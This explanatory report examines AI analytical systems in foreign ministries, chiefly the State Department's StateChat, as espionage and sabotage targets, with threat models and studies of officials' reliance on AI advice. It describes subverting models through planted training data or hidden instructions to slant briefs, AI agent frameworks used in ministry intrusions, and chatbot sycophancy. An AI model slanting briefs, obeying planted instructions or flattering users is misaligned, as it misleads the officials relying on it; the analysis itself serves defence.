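# AI analytical systems in government as strategic assets and security targets

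## What are AI analytical systems, and how do governments use them in diplomacy?

An AI analytical system is an AI model, together with its data, software, supplier and users, that a government uses to inform official judgements. Most recent systems use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. Foreign ministries use these systems to translate and summarise reporting, search old files, help draft cables (the formal written reports that diplomats send from their posts) and, in a few cases, estimate where violence may break out.

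An AI analytical system holds some of a government's information, records the questions its officials ask and influences their conclusions. A rival state may therefore want to read it, alter it or cut off access to it. The best-documented system of this kind is StateChat, the US State Department's internal chatbot.

### The parts of a system, and one request through them

Suppose an embassy officer is meeting the host country's fisheries ministry tomorrow. She asks the chatbot for a brief on the fishing rights dispute, covering what her side conceded in the last round and what the other side will probably ask for now.

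The model, which produces the answer, consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Training adjusts these numbers, often many billions of them, until the model predicts the next fragment of a text well. The weights normally stay fixed after that, so they contain nothing about later events. As of March 2026, after a change of supplier, StateChat ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with training data that ended in May 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). Such a model would contain nothing about a round of fisheries talks held last month.

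Some ministries also fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Training on a few thousand past briefs, for instance, would teach it the ministry's style and usual order of topics. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which can retain traces of the examples. A ministry can instead use a model as the developer delivers it.

The facts about last month's talks have to come from a document store through retrieval, in which software fetches documents from the store or the web and gives them to the model with the officer's request. In a common design, the software first cuts every document into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then turns the request into a similar list, picks the passages whose numbers are closest to it, and drops any that the officer has no right to see. For the fisheries brief, it might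 find two cables, a table of catches and the minutes of the last round. The U.S. State Department's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026) recounts that early testers of StateChat quickly noticed the lack of retrieval. The first version had no link to internal systems and needed hours to process an uploaded document, and the testers' experience made document upload and links to department data high priorities.

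The software now combines the officer's question, the passages, and usually some standing instructions from the ministry about tone and permitted topics. This combined text, called the prompt, is everything the model is given, and the model writes the brief from it. The system may then keep a log of the question, the passages and the answer. Other people can read these logs. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte was helping the State Department analyse StateChat's prompts and answers, officials said in Nextgov/FCW's *State’s AI chatbot journey started with collaboration* (2024).

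The computing often happens outside the ministry. A ministry can rent a model that runs in a cloud company's data centres or run one on its own machines, and an embassy officer sees no difference on screen. If it rents, the supplier keeps the weights and decides when to update or retire them. To run its own model, the ministry must obtain the weights and find the staff.

In the last step, she reads the brief. She may check the catch figures against the table, or she may have only ten minutes and accept them unchecked. If she later reports on the meeting in a cable that goes into the document store, the next officer's brief will draw on it, along with any error she let through.

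### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and it fails if the other delegation learns what the officer asked. Integrity means that nobody alters anything without authority, and it fails if someone tampers with a figure in the catch table. Availability means that the system works when its users need it, and it fails if the service is down on the morning of the meeting. Each property takes a different form in each part of the system.

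| Part | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and weights | Outsiders cannot copy the weights | The weights are the ones that the developer tested | The ministry can go on running the model |
| Fine-tuning | Nobody can extract the ministry's examples from the model | Nobody has slipped false examples into the set | The ministry can repeat the training on another model |
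| Document store and retrieval | Users find only what they have a right to read | Documents match the originals, and nobody has tampered with the search | Search works at a remote post as well as in the capital |
| Prompts and logs | Questions stay inside the ministry | The log matches what the user asked and what came back | Investigators can find the log after an incident |
| Hosting and supplier | The host's staff and other customers cannot read the traffic | Updates come from the supplier and contain no hidden changes | The service survives a power cut, a dispute or a cancelled contract |
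| The official | The reader shows the brief only to people entitled to it | The reader compares the answer with its sources | Somebody can still write the brief by hand |

Language models make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them, so a wrong answer is not in itself a breach of integrity. An officer who spots a false catch figure usually cannot tell from the figure alone whether the model made a mistake or somebody planted the figure.

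### StateChat

State Department staff produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, in addition to media summaries, trade analyses and reports from some 270 embassies and consulates, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. The Fund, which finances technology projects across the US government, put $18.2 million into the department's generative AI, including a chatbot, infrastructure, rules and training. Officials wanted a tool that could handle material too sensitive for public chatbots. In 2024 they emphasized research over writing. The chatbot was to gather and translate what analysts had collected during the year for large recurring reports, such as those on human rights and human trafficking, and suggest where each item belonged.

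The department's Center for Analytics led the work, and outside firms did much of it. Nextgov/FCW reported in 2024 that the model came from OpenAI through Microsoft's Azure cloud, Palantir was helping to build the user interface and connect the models, and Bright Star was carrying out independent checks. Including Deloitte, at least five companies were involved in the chatbot, and each is part of the analytical system in the sense used here.

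StateChat grew quickly, from about 150 testers over several weeks in 2024 to 8,000 users in a five-month trial. *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reports 23,000 users at the end of the first quarter of regular operation. By September 2025, 45,000 to 50,000 of the department's 80,000 workers were using it (Defense One, 2025), and by June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users. The Fund's account presents that last number alongside "98% adoption", which refers to the share of diplomatic posts, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. The 62,000 users make up a little under 80 percent of staff, and the count doesn't show how often each of them uses the tool.

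Before StateChat could handle real departmental work, the U.S. State Department had to obtain a security authorisation for it. The department sought the "High" level, the strictest for US civilian systems, which took about a year. It considers the year well spent because a lower level would have excluded cables, internal reports and files on SharePoint (Microsoft's document-sharing software), and the system would have lost most of its value without them. The authorisation covers material up to "sensitive but unclassified", meaning information that needs protection but is not officially secret, and excludes classified reporting. The fisheries officer could therefore use an ordinary cable about the last round, but not an intercepted message about the other side's instructions.

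Published figures for the time StateChat saves measure different things. The department surveyed users between 26 August and 26 September 2025. About 3,700 people began the survey, and 2,706 answered enough of it to count. They reported saving an average of 1.6 hours per week per task, so someone who uses the tool for several tasks would save more in total. The Technology Modernization Fund reports savings of about 2 hours a week per user across all tasks. It also reports 20,000 hours saved a week across the most common uses and projects nearly 2 million hours for 2026.

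These numbers are hard to reconcile. Two hours a week for each of 62,000 people would be more than 6 million hours a year, three times the projection, which presumably covers only regular users or only some tasks. Every figure for which the method is known also relies on users' own reports. Anyone could choose to answer the survey, so enthusiasts may well have been more likely to reply, and Smith notes that the department itself cautioned against drawing statistical inferences from it. Among regular users who reported no saving, some cited the quality of the answers and others the time they spent checking them. The survey supports the claim that many users find StateChat useful, but it is a weak basis for estimating hours saved across the department.

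### What officials do with these systems

Much of the documented use of AI at the State Department is routine, but some of it comes close to decision-making. In June 2025 the department announced in a cable that it would use StateChat to pick members of the panels that decide promotions, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff* (2025). A spokesperson said that AI would not do the evaluations themselves. Kruchoski, in *Leading from the Edge*, an article for the *Foreign Service Journal*, describes an officer who used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major policy speech, bring together the cable traffic and draft strategic recommendations, finishing several days' work in an afternoon. Other diplomats have built chatbots for negotiation training and a tool that briefs staff on their way to a new post.

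Kruchoski, a former senior official at the department, says the tools he describes are "not for high-stakes use". He also reports that staff use commercial tools on personal devices when the official ones do not meet their needs, so the analytical system a ministry uses in practice can include tools it has not authorised.

The British Foreign Office sets a different limit on AI use. In an April written answer to Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, the minister Malhotra (2026) said that staff routinely use AI for administration, research and filling in standard templates, but not to draft policy advice. AI may still influence that advice, since an official who writes it by hand can take the facts and their order from a machine's summary. In a June answer, also headed *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, Malhotra (2026) named Microsoft Copilot, which all staff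 may use, as the only generative AI tool cleared for use there. The ministry also runs a narrower tool that sorts incoming correspondence and looks up earlier replies. Staff write and sign off the answers, according to the FCDO's *Correspondence Triage*, the official record of the tool.

Germany has put more emphasis on who owns the infrastructure. Its Foreign Office has a data and AI platform called PLAIN, which Bundesdruckerei develops and operates for the ministry's IT unit. Bundesdruckerei's *PLAIN* describes the platform as "sovereign" infrastructure. *PLAIN 2.0* (Mangelsdorf, 2026), a presentation by the ministry's chief data scientist, offers the new version to other federal agencies. One prototype on the platform collects documents from the United Nations' digital library so that language models can analyse and summarise them, according to *Use Data Faster* by the contractor, Telekom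 MMS.

The German ministry also built an early-warning tool, PREVIEW. According to *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, it ran every quarter on public data about armed clashes, terrorism, economic conditions and the brightness of lights at night. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, scored every country for the likelihood of violent escalation within a year. Officials used the ten highest scores to decide where to send diplomats and money for prevention. Unlike a chatbot, a tool of this sort takes no typed questions, so it has no prompts to steal, but its output feeds directly into a decision. The EU's diplomatic service uses a comparable European Commission index, which looks one to four years ahead, in its annual early-warning exercise.

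Evidence is thinnest for negotiation support. Slunkin reports that in late 2024, Ukrainian officials and unofficial mediators tested a tool from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It drew on hundreds of historical peace treaties to draft alternative ceasefire clauses and identify who might wreck a deal. This test preceded formal talks and does not establish that the tool influenced a negotiating position.

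Much of the other literature describes proposals. Slunkin's report opens with a scene set in 2028, in which a fictional platform called "Morpheus" helps to defuse a naval standoff within hours. His negotiation laboratory, "Conflict Watch" tool and virtual twin of a foreign negotiator are also recommendations or forecasts. The State Department's plan to move from chatbots to agents, AI programs that carry out a chain of tasks with less human direction, is further along because the department already has the platform and the users. MeriTalk still lists it among the department's future plans.

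### Strategic assets and security targets

A system is a strategic asset if its loss would weaken the state against its rivals. It is a security target if a rival has reason to attack it. Many systems are both, but some are only one. If the British tool for sorting correspondence failed, staff would answer letters more slowly and no rival would gain much. A hostile service might still want to read the letters, especially during a crisis, when citizens write in about relatives abroad. Less often, a system is an asset but not a target. A system that monitors compliance with an arms treaty could be valuable to its owner, but a rival that complies would benefit from having that confirmed and so has little reason to interfere.

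StateChat fits the definition of a target more easily than that of an asset. It has links to cables and internal reports, which is enough to interest a foreign intelligence service. It is less clear that losing it would weaken the United States, since the State Department was already producing 6,300 cables a day in 2023, before StateChat existed, and users report that it saves them an hour or two a week. Its loss could matter more if staff hand over more of their work to AI agents and get out of the habit of doing it themselves.

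## What would a foreign state gain by attacking one?

A foreign state that attacked an analytical system could learn what the government using it knows and intends, steer that government's conclusions, disable the system at a chosen moment, or copy it to predict what the government will do. Intelligence services can already learn secrets and influence governments in other ways, such as bribing an official or reading email, so attacking the system is worth the trouble only where it offers more than those methods do.

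Pursuing one of these gains can also prevent another. An attacker who shuts a system down can no longer read it, and one who alters its answers risks being discovered and losing access. An intelligence service able to do all of these things would probably begin by reading and might never go further.

### Learning what a government knows and intends

The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22 shows how a state can benefit from knowing an opponent's intentions. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that Japan keep six tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for every ten kept by the United States. Japan wanted seven. A small American codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley, later known as the Black Chamber, was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegates. On 28 November 1921 Tokyo told the delegates to fall back to 6.5 if they had to and, if that failed,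 to accept 6 in return for limits on fortifications in the Pacific. Hughes held out for 6. Japan agreed in December, and the treaty barred new fortifications at many of the naval bases in the western Pacific.

Under the treaty the United States would end up with 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan with 315,000. Compared with that total, Japan would have had 26,250 more tons at a ratio of 6.5 to 10 and 52,500 more at 7 to 10. The larger gain equals one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

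A small calculation shows how knowing the fallback position moves the settlement. Suppose a treaty at 6 was worth 10 points to Hughes, a treaty at 6.5 was worth 8, and no treaty was worth nothing, and that Japan was certain to accept 6.5. If p is the chance that Japan will give way at 6, insisting on 6 is worth 10p on average, so Hughes should insist only if p is above 0.8. Without the telegram he might put p at 0.5, which would make insisting worth only 5 points, so he should settle at 6.5 for 8. The telegram raises his estimate almost to 1, so he insists and gets 10. Japan's minimum and the fleets are the same in both cases, and the ratio falls from 6.5 to 6 because Hughes no longer has to guess that minimum.

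The telegram is worth less to a negotiator who is already confident. At p = 0.9 he would have insisted without it, and the situation in 1921 may have been similar. Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, doubted that his country could afford a shipbuilding race with the United States, and the limits on bases gave Japan something in return. The Americans certainly learned from the decrypts how far Japan would go, but it is harder to show that Hughes would have settled for less without them.

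In 1921, reading telegrams was enough to learn the fallback position. An analytical system could reveal such a position earlier, because officials ask questions before they write instructions. Suppose the fisheries officer's government publicly demands half of the catch, and she asks the chatbot for past cases in which her government accepted 40 percent. Her question suggests that 40 percent is under discussion, even if nobody has yet put that in a cable or an email. Reading many officers' questions together would also show which subjects a ministry has begun to worry about and which it knows little about.

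An analytical system is a more useful target than an email account when the attacker does not know where to look. An email account holds one person's correspondence, while a document store with retrieval covers many posts and years and includes a tool for searching them. The system can also be more useful than a bribed official, who sees only some of the files, takes time to recruit and may confess or be working for the other side. The older methods are better when the attacker knows whose email contains the secret, or when nobody has written it down and an official has to be recruited. A well-placed official can also report what the minister said in private and explain which of two contradictory papers matters.

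How much an attacker could learn also depends on which part of the system they reach. Taking over one officer's account should expose only the documents that officer may read, while access to the logs or the whole document store would expose far more. StateChat also excludes classified material. A fallback position in a major arms negotiation would normally be classified, so an attacker would be more likely to find one there for a trade or fishing dispute.

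### Steering the government's conclusions

By tampering with an analytical system, a foreign state might change what officials think, whereas reading their email would only reveal it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide such attacks into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker's interests. They write that subversion could produce, for example, intelligence analysis that consistently underestimates an adversary or policy briefings that lean towards an adversary's interests.

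A foreign state that subverted such a system could bias its briefs without making it state anything false. The system could put one side's argument first in every brief, or leave out a cable that reports a broken promise. The attacker might do this by planting training data or hiding instructions in a document, and these methods differ greatly in difficulty.

The older way to steer a ministry is to recruit an official. Unlike a bias planted in an AI model, a recruited official can argue, respond to objections and choose when to speak. But the official is one voice among many, and colleagues can openly disagree. A shared model helps to write the briefs on both sides of an internal argument, so a bias planted in it could influence both.

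Banerjee and Aarne consider a general political slant, such as sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party, the least worrying kind of subversion because standard tests find it fairly easily. A slant confined to one fishing dispute would probably be harder to find, since few testers would think to ask about it, but it would also gain the attacker less.

### Why a shared model is a more valuable target

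A government protects itself against individual mistakes by collecting many reports. Suppose twenty officers each estimate a neighbouring country's annual fish catch, and each is typically wrong by 10,000 tonnes. If their mistakes are independent, some guess too high and others too low, and the average is usually much closer than a single estimate. If they all rely on the same model, they will tend to err in the same direction.

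Let n be the number of reports, s the typical error of each one (its standard deviation) and r the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the average, which is the square of its typical error, adds up n separate variances of s² and n(n − 1) shared terms of rs², and divides the total by n²:

variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

With n = 20 and s = 10 (in thousands of tonnes), independent reports give a variance of 100/20 = 5 and a typical error of about 2,200 tonnes. With r = 0.5, the variance is 100 × (0.5 + 0.025) = 52.5 and the typical error is about 7,200 tonnes. Twenty reports are then about as accurate as two independent ones. Adding more reports hardly helps, because the error cannot fall below s√r, or about 7,100 tonnes.

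Correlated errors would also make the reports look more reliable than they are. The estimates lie closer together, and here their typical spread falls from 10,000 tonnes to about 7,100. A reader in the capital would see more agreement among the officers and might trust the average more, although it has become less accurate.

Errors can arise without an attacker, but a planted bias is worse because it does not average out at all. If someone alters the shared model so that every estimate is 5,000 tonnes too low, the average will also be 5,000 tonnes too low, whether there are twenty reports or two thousand. If twenty officers made their own estimates instead, a bribed officer who lowered his by 5,000 tonnes would move the average by only 250. To move it by 5,000, he would have to be wrong by 100,000 tonnes, and somebody would notice an error that large.

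The value of 0.5 is illustrative and was not measured at any ministry. Diplomats' errors were correlated before they had chatbots, because they read the same newspapers and talk to the same contacts, so the relevant quantity is how much a shared model raises that correlation. Officers can also reduce the effect of a planted bias by checking the model's figures. If half of them replaced the model's figure with a sound one of their own, the average would be off by 2,500 tonnes instead of 5,000.

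A system shared by many users is a more valuable target because one successful attack reaches all of them. In StateChat's case, that means most of the department's staff. Intelligence services have exploited shared suppliers before. The CIA and West German intelligence, for example, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to many governments. Sharing one system also helps the defender, who can put money and skilled staff into it instead of spreading them over dozens of small ones.

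### Disabling the system at a chosen moment

An attack on a shared system might stop a whole ministry from working, which a bribed official or a stolen mailbox password normally would not. The attacker could time it for the first hours of a crisis or the last night of a negotiation.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) links a country's AI capability to its supply of specialised chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, any of which a rival state can try to reduce. The rival might use physical force, as Iran did when it sent drones against data centres, or it might use cyberattacks, economic pressure or diplomacy. The paper's model describes national competition qualitatively and does not estimate what a foreign ministry would lose. It is still relevant to a ministry that rents its AI, because an attack on the supplier's data centre could cut off the service even if the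 ministry's own network were untouched.

An outage of StateChat would do only modest harm at present. At two hours saved per week, a user would lose about 24 minutes in a one-day outage. An attacker trying to paralyse the State Department would do more damage by taking down its email or network. Disabling the analytical system alone makes sense only if officials depend on it for something they can't do quickly by hand, such as going through thousands of pages in a foreign language overnight. A few offices could depend on it this much even if the average user does not.

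The attack would also end the attacker's access to the system. An intelligence service that had spent months getting in would have to value a day of confusion more than the ability to keep reading the system's contents, and it is more likely to do so on the eve of a war than during a trade dispute.

### Copying the system to predict its user

A foreign state that obtained a copy of an analytical system could ask it questions that nobody in the ministry has asked. The state could describe a planned move, such as sending patrol boats into disputed waters, and see what brief the system writes. It could then change the details and try again as often as it liked, without sending any traffic through the ministry's network. Asking a bribed official the same questions would reveal to the official what the state was considering.

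A copy of the model alone would be of limited use to a foreign state, since suppliers sell the same models to many customers. The attacker would also need the owner's documents, standing instructions and any fine-tuning. Even a complete copy would become less accurate as the original received new cables. It would also predict only the brief, which the minister making the decision might ignore or never read. A copy is therefore most useful where officials follow the system closely, but today's chatbots mostly help with research and drafting.

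*Automatic Diplomatic* (2023), an essay on AI in relations between great powers, argues that AI systems used in diplomacy would inevitably attract attempts at manipulation and reverse engineering. It uses Taiwan to illustrate the danger of accurate prediction. The United States has long left it unclear whether it would defend the island. If China could simulate American leaders well enough to know whether they would intervene, that ambiguity would lose much of its deterrent effect.

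The reasoning resembles the naval case. Suppose China's leaders thought they would lose three times as much in a war with the United States as they would gain by seizing Taiwan unopposed. They would hold back whenever they put the chance of American intervention above one in four. If American policy were deliberately ambiguous, they might put the chance at one in two and never attack. With a good simulation, they could wait for a month when the chance had fallen to one in ten and attack then, even though American policy was the same on average.

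The essay's Taiwan example is about simulating leaders in general and does not require a stolen system. A rival could try to build a simulation from speeches, memoirs and past decisions. A copied system would add the private files that officials consult, but it is unknown how much these would improve the prediction. The essay does not place AI in diplomacy among the top risks of advanced models.

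### Evidence that states want what these systems hold

The clearest sign of demand comes from the Chinese company Zhengzhou Zhirong Network Technology (ZRON), whose internal documents the Wall Street Journal reported on in September 2026. According to *Союз союзом, а разведка по расписанию* (Antipov, 2026), which draws on the Journal's report, ZRON offered customers its own analysis along with material it presented as coming from the government email systems of several countries. The material included Russian diplomatic correspondence, papers on foreign leaders' visits to the Philippines, the minutes of a 2023 meeting in the Pakistani prime minister's office, and a letter, apparently sent from the Vatican after Pope Francis's death, with details of a Taiwanese delegation and its flights.

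ZRON planned to have AI sort the documents, link events chronologically and write intelligence reports for the Chinese police and security services. One employee suggested letting the model assess risks and draft recommendations, so that people would only have to upload the files. As Antipov notes, the documents do not prove that ZRON itself stole every file or delivered the whole collection to Chinese agencies, and specialists could not confirm that all of it was authentic.

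ZRON, the company selling the documents, was building its own AI analytical system from governments' mail. No one has reported that it broke into a government's analytical system. But its business shows that somebody expected to sell organised, searchable diplomatic material, and a ministry's analytical system contains the same kind of material.

Intruders also reached the foreign ministries of South Korea, Greece and Austria, in breaches that came to light in 2026. Nobody has reported that the intruders accessed an analytical system.

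Park (2026), in *Personal data of 10,000 diplomats leaked in suspected cyberattack*, reports that attackers had access to the training website of South Korea's national diplomatic academy from April 2025 to early February 2026. The site held names, user IDs, email addresses and lecture videos, but had no connection to the foreign ministry's internal network. Its roughly 10,000 accounts amounted to a nearly complete list of ministry staff. Officials had not identified the attackers and did not rule out North Korea.

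The Austrian case was smaller. On 12 and 13 November 2026, hackers got into a website that an outside company ran for the Foreign Ministry and viewed the names and official contact details of staff in Vienna and abroad (Antoniuk, 2026, *Hackers breach Austrian Foreign Ministry website, access diplomats' contact details*). Austria has not attributed the attack to anyone, but it blamed Russia for a campaign of several weeks against the same ministry in 2019-20, which its National Security Council called a targeted operation to gather intelligence.

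Staff lists are mainly useful for the older methods, because an intelligence service can use them to choose whom to approach and whose name to forge on an email. The South Korean and Austrian breaches may therefore indicate interest in diplomats, but they are weak evidence of interest in analytical systems.

The Greek case comes closer because the intruders read mail. *China-Linked Hackers Breached Greece's Foreign Ministry, Cyber Chief Says* (Carassava, 2026) reports that a group linked to the Chinese state gained access to data on diplomats and other staff. Athens learned from a third party that hackers were reading the ministry's mailboxes, according to the newspaper Kathimerini, as cited in *Grèce : des pirates liés à la Chine ont lu les e-mails* (Baros, 2026).

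The security company CrowdStrike has described what appears to be the same intrusion. According to its account in Ethnos' *Πώς έγινε η κυβερνοεπίθεση στο υπουργείο Εξωτερικών* (2026), the attackers had a file exported from the organisation's mail server in 2022, containing authentication keys that the organisation had probably never replaced. They used the keys to forge an administrator's credentials and open mailboxes. They found remote-access settings in the sent messages, which helped them get into the internal network. The attackers, who were again using AI rather than targeting it, directed the work through ARTEX, a framework of AI agents that ran partly on the Chinese model DeepSeek.

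The identification of the ministry as the target is not certain. CrowdStrike referred only to a Greek government entity, as iGuRu.gr's *VAPOR PANDA και ARTEX* (2026) points out. The purpose is also open to dispute. Michalis Bletsas, who heads Greece's National Cybersecurity Authority, said that such hackers mainly want to cause public concern, according to ProtoThema's *Greek Foreign Ministry cyberattack linked to known Chinese hacker group* (2026). Espionage seems a more natural explanation, since the intruders read mailboxes quietly until an outsider noticed.

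Bosch's *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that US officials suspect hackers also used ARTEX in intrusions at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. The claim comes from the New York Times, and EconoTimes' *Report Says Chinese-Linked Hackers Likely Targeted U.S. Government Networks* (2026) adds that the significance of the breaches remained unclear. It is too early to count these intrusions as evidence about analytical systems.

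Chinese-linked hackers have also targeted people who work on AI policy. In July 2026, one group posed as a former White House science official and invited experts at universities, think tanks and law firms to join a fake advisory committee (Greig, 2026, *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*). The group then sent links to a page designed to steal passwords.

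### Is it just one more office computer system?

A sceptic can use most of this evidence to argue that an analytical system deserves no special attention. The attackers targeted email because it works. In a separate campaign linked to Russia, hackers got into at least 284 inboxes between September 2024 and March 2026, according to Greek Reporter's *Russian-Linked Hack Targets Greece’s Top Military Body in Major European Cyberattack* (2026). Greece's military high command accounted for 27 of them, including those of defence attachés in India and Bosnia. Much of what StateChat can retrieve also exists elsewhere on the department's network. ZRON's business strengthens the argument, because a thief who can organise stolen mail with his own AI has less need of the ministry's search tool.

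For now, the sceptic is largely right that reading the system's contents is the same kind of espionage as stealing mail. The system does give an attacker two real advantages: a record of officials' questions and the convenience of finding many posts' documents in one place.

The possibility of steering officials through the system is harder to dismiss. Copying a thousand officials' mailboxes doesn't let an attacker change what those officials read. He could send forged messages from accounts he controls, but each would have to convince its recipient and might prompt a phone call to check it. A bias in a shared model would reach officials through a tool their own ministry gave them.

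Banerjee and Aarne agree with sceptics that attacks meant only to degrade a model are unlikely at the level of AI they considered. States have usually reserved sabotage for weapons programmes and critical infrastructure, as with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Banerjee and Aarne expect such attacks to become more likely as AI becomes central to weapons. They also expect the incentive to tamper with AI to grow as it is used more, and give the example of North Korea learning that the US government relies on AI agents for its paperwork.

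No public case shows a foreign state steering a ministry through its analytical system, but the breaches above suggest some caution in concluding that it hasn't happened. South Korea's foreign ministry learned of the intruders from its intelligence service after almost ten months, and Greece learned from a third party. The 284 inboxes came to light because the hackers left their server exposed. Investigators can look for records of access when mail is stolen, but a slanted brief may look like an ordinary mistake by the model.

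## Do officials rely on these systems enough for tampering to matter?

Altering a system's answers is worth an attacker's effort only if it changes decisions, and most altered answers probably would not. An altered answer can change a decision only if it reaches someone who decides, that person believes it and would otherwise have thought something different, and no other source exposes it before the decision.

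### From an altered answer to a changed decision

Suppose an attacker has altered a ministry's chatbot so that its briefs on trade and fishing disputes recommend settling early. Take 1,000 of these briefs. If the recommendation survives the officer's editing and reaches the minister in 3 cases out of 10, 300 remain. If she believes it in 2 out of 10 of those, 60 remain. In 6 out of 10 of these she may have intended to settle early anyway, which leaves 24. If a colleague, an ambassador or an intelligence report exposes the bad advice half of the time, 12 decisions change:

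1,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 12

The 0.2 is close to the rate at which young members of the public followed wrong AI advice in an experiment described below. The other numbers are guesses that show how quickly influence can disappear. Doubling any one of them doubles the result, but an attacker can't always raise one without lowering another. The further advice is from the minister's own view, the more it could change her decision, but the harder it is to believe. The attacker would do best by shifting her view slightly on questions she has not thought about much.

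A shared model also gives the attacker several tries at the same decision. If twenty papers carried the altered advice and each had an independent 1.2 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.988²⁰, or about 21 percent. The real figure could be much lower, because a minister who distrusts the first paper will probably distrust the other nineteen. It could be higher if she takes agreement among twenty posts as confirmation.

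How often a system's answers reach a minister depends partly on the ministry's rules, such as the British rule against drafting policy advice with AI. Slunkin expects AI to remain a tool for diplomats in the short term. If he is right, the model's answers will usually pass through a diplomat before they reach a minister, so an attacker will have to tamper with the model and also get the result past the diplomat.

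### How often people follow wrong advice

The largest experiment on this question dates from 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly obscured picture in each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

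People changed their answer 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people who knew least about AI, 25 percent among those who knew a little more, and 16 percent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate by less than 2 percentage points.

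These rates do not measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, isolated automation bias by looking at wrong advice in the easier rounds, where people could check the picture themselves. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. After adjustment for differences such as skill at the task, 18.2 percent of the public group and 8.3 percent of the cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice. Both figures probably understate how persuasive the algorithm was, because people whose first answer was already wrong had no right answer to abandon.

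Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that the comparison cannot prove it. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or machine, was described as extensively tested. Trusting a tested adviser is reasonable, but it could help an attacker. A security authorisation like StateChat's offers similar reassurance, and officials would go on trusting it if somebody tampered with the system afterwards.

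In the same experiment, Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this is weaker evidence of resistance to AI than it seems. They count any failure to switch answers as a rejection, and their trial counts suggest that the 45 percent includes people whose first answer already agreed with the advice.

Reading a brief is also very different from identifying an aircraft in ten seconds. The fisheries officer has more time, but she has to open the forty cables to check a summary of them. She may also become less careful as the system improves. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An attacker could benefit from waiting until users had come to trust a good system.

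No published experiment appears to have tested serving diplomats or intelligence analysts using language models in their own work. Studies of other people give mixed results. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered questions, read an AI analysis and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent. With the worst of the models, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6.6 percent of cases, and some said they had deferred to the analysis as a reliable or expert source. Nobody had tampered with these models, so these cases came from ordinary mistakes, and a model built to mislead on a chosen question might mislead people more often.

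People can also find an adviser convincing without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. People may have firmer views about giving to charity than about another country's fish catch, so the result is most relevant to officials who have already made up their minds.

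### Ministers who ignore advice

Many ministers have already made up their minds by the time they receive analysis. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist who studied intelligence failures, argued that leaders tend to resist evidence that a policy is failing, because they need confidence to win support for it and intelligence often raises doubts. Paul Pillar, who coordinated US intelligence assessments on the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, wrote that no policymaker asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war. Leaders who can ignore a large intelligence service can also ignore an AI system.

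People also ignore machines in emergencies. The US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

This is good evidence against the idea that an attacker could talk a determined government out of its policy. It is weaker evidence about the many smaller decisions on which few people in a ministry have strong views, such as whether to raise a dispute at the next meeting. It also concerns unwelcome advice, whereas an attacker who wanted a government to continue with a mistaken policy would only have to supply arguments that its leaders would like to hear.

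Even untampered chatbots favor users' existing views to some extent. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, found that the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it. Tampering may have little additional effect where a model already flatters an official's views.

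A system can also influence a minister who never follows its recommendations, because it helps to choose what she reads. When staff produce thousands of cables a day, she can read only a tiny fraction of them. If the system leaves a warning out of her summary, she can't consider it unless someone else shows it to her.

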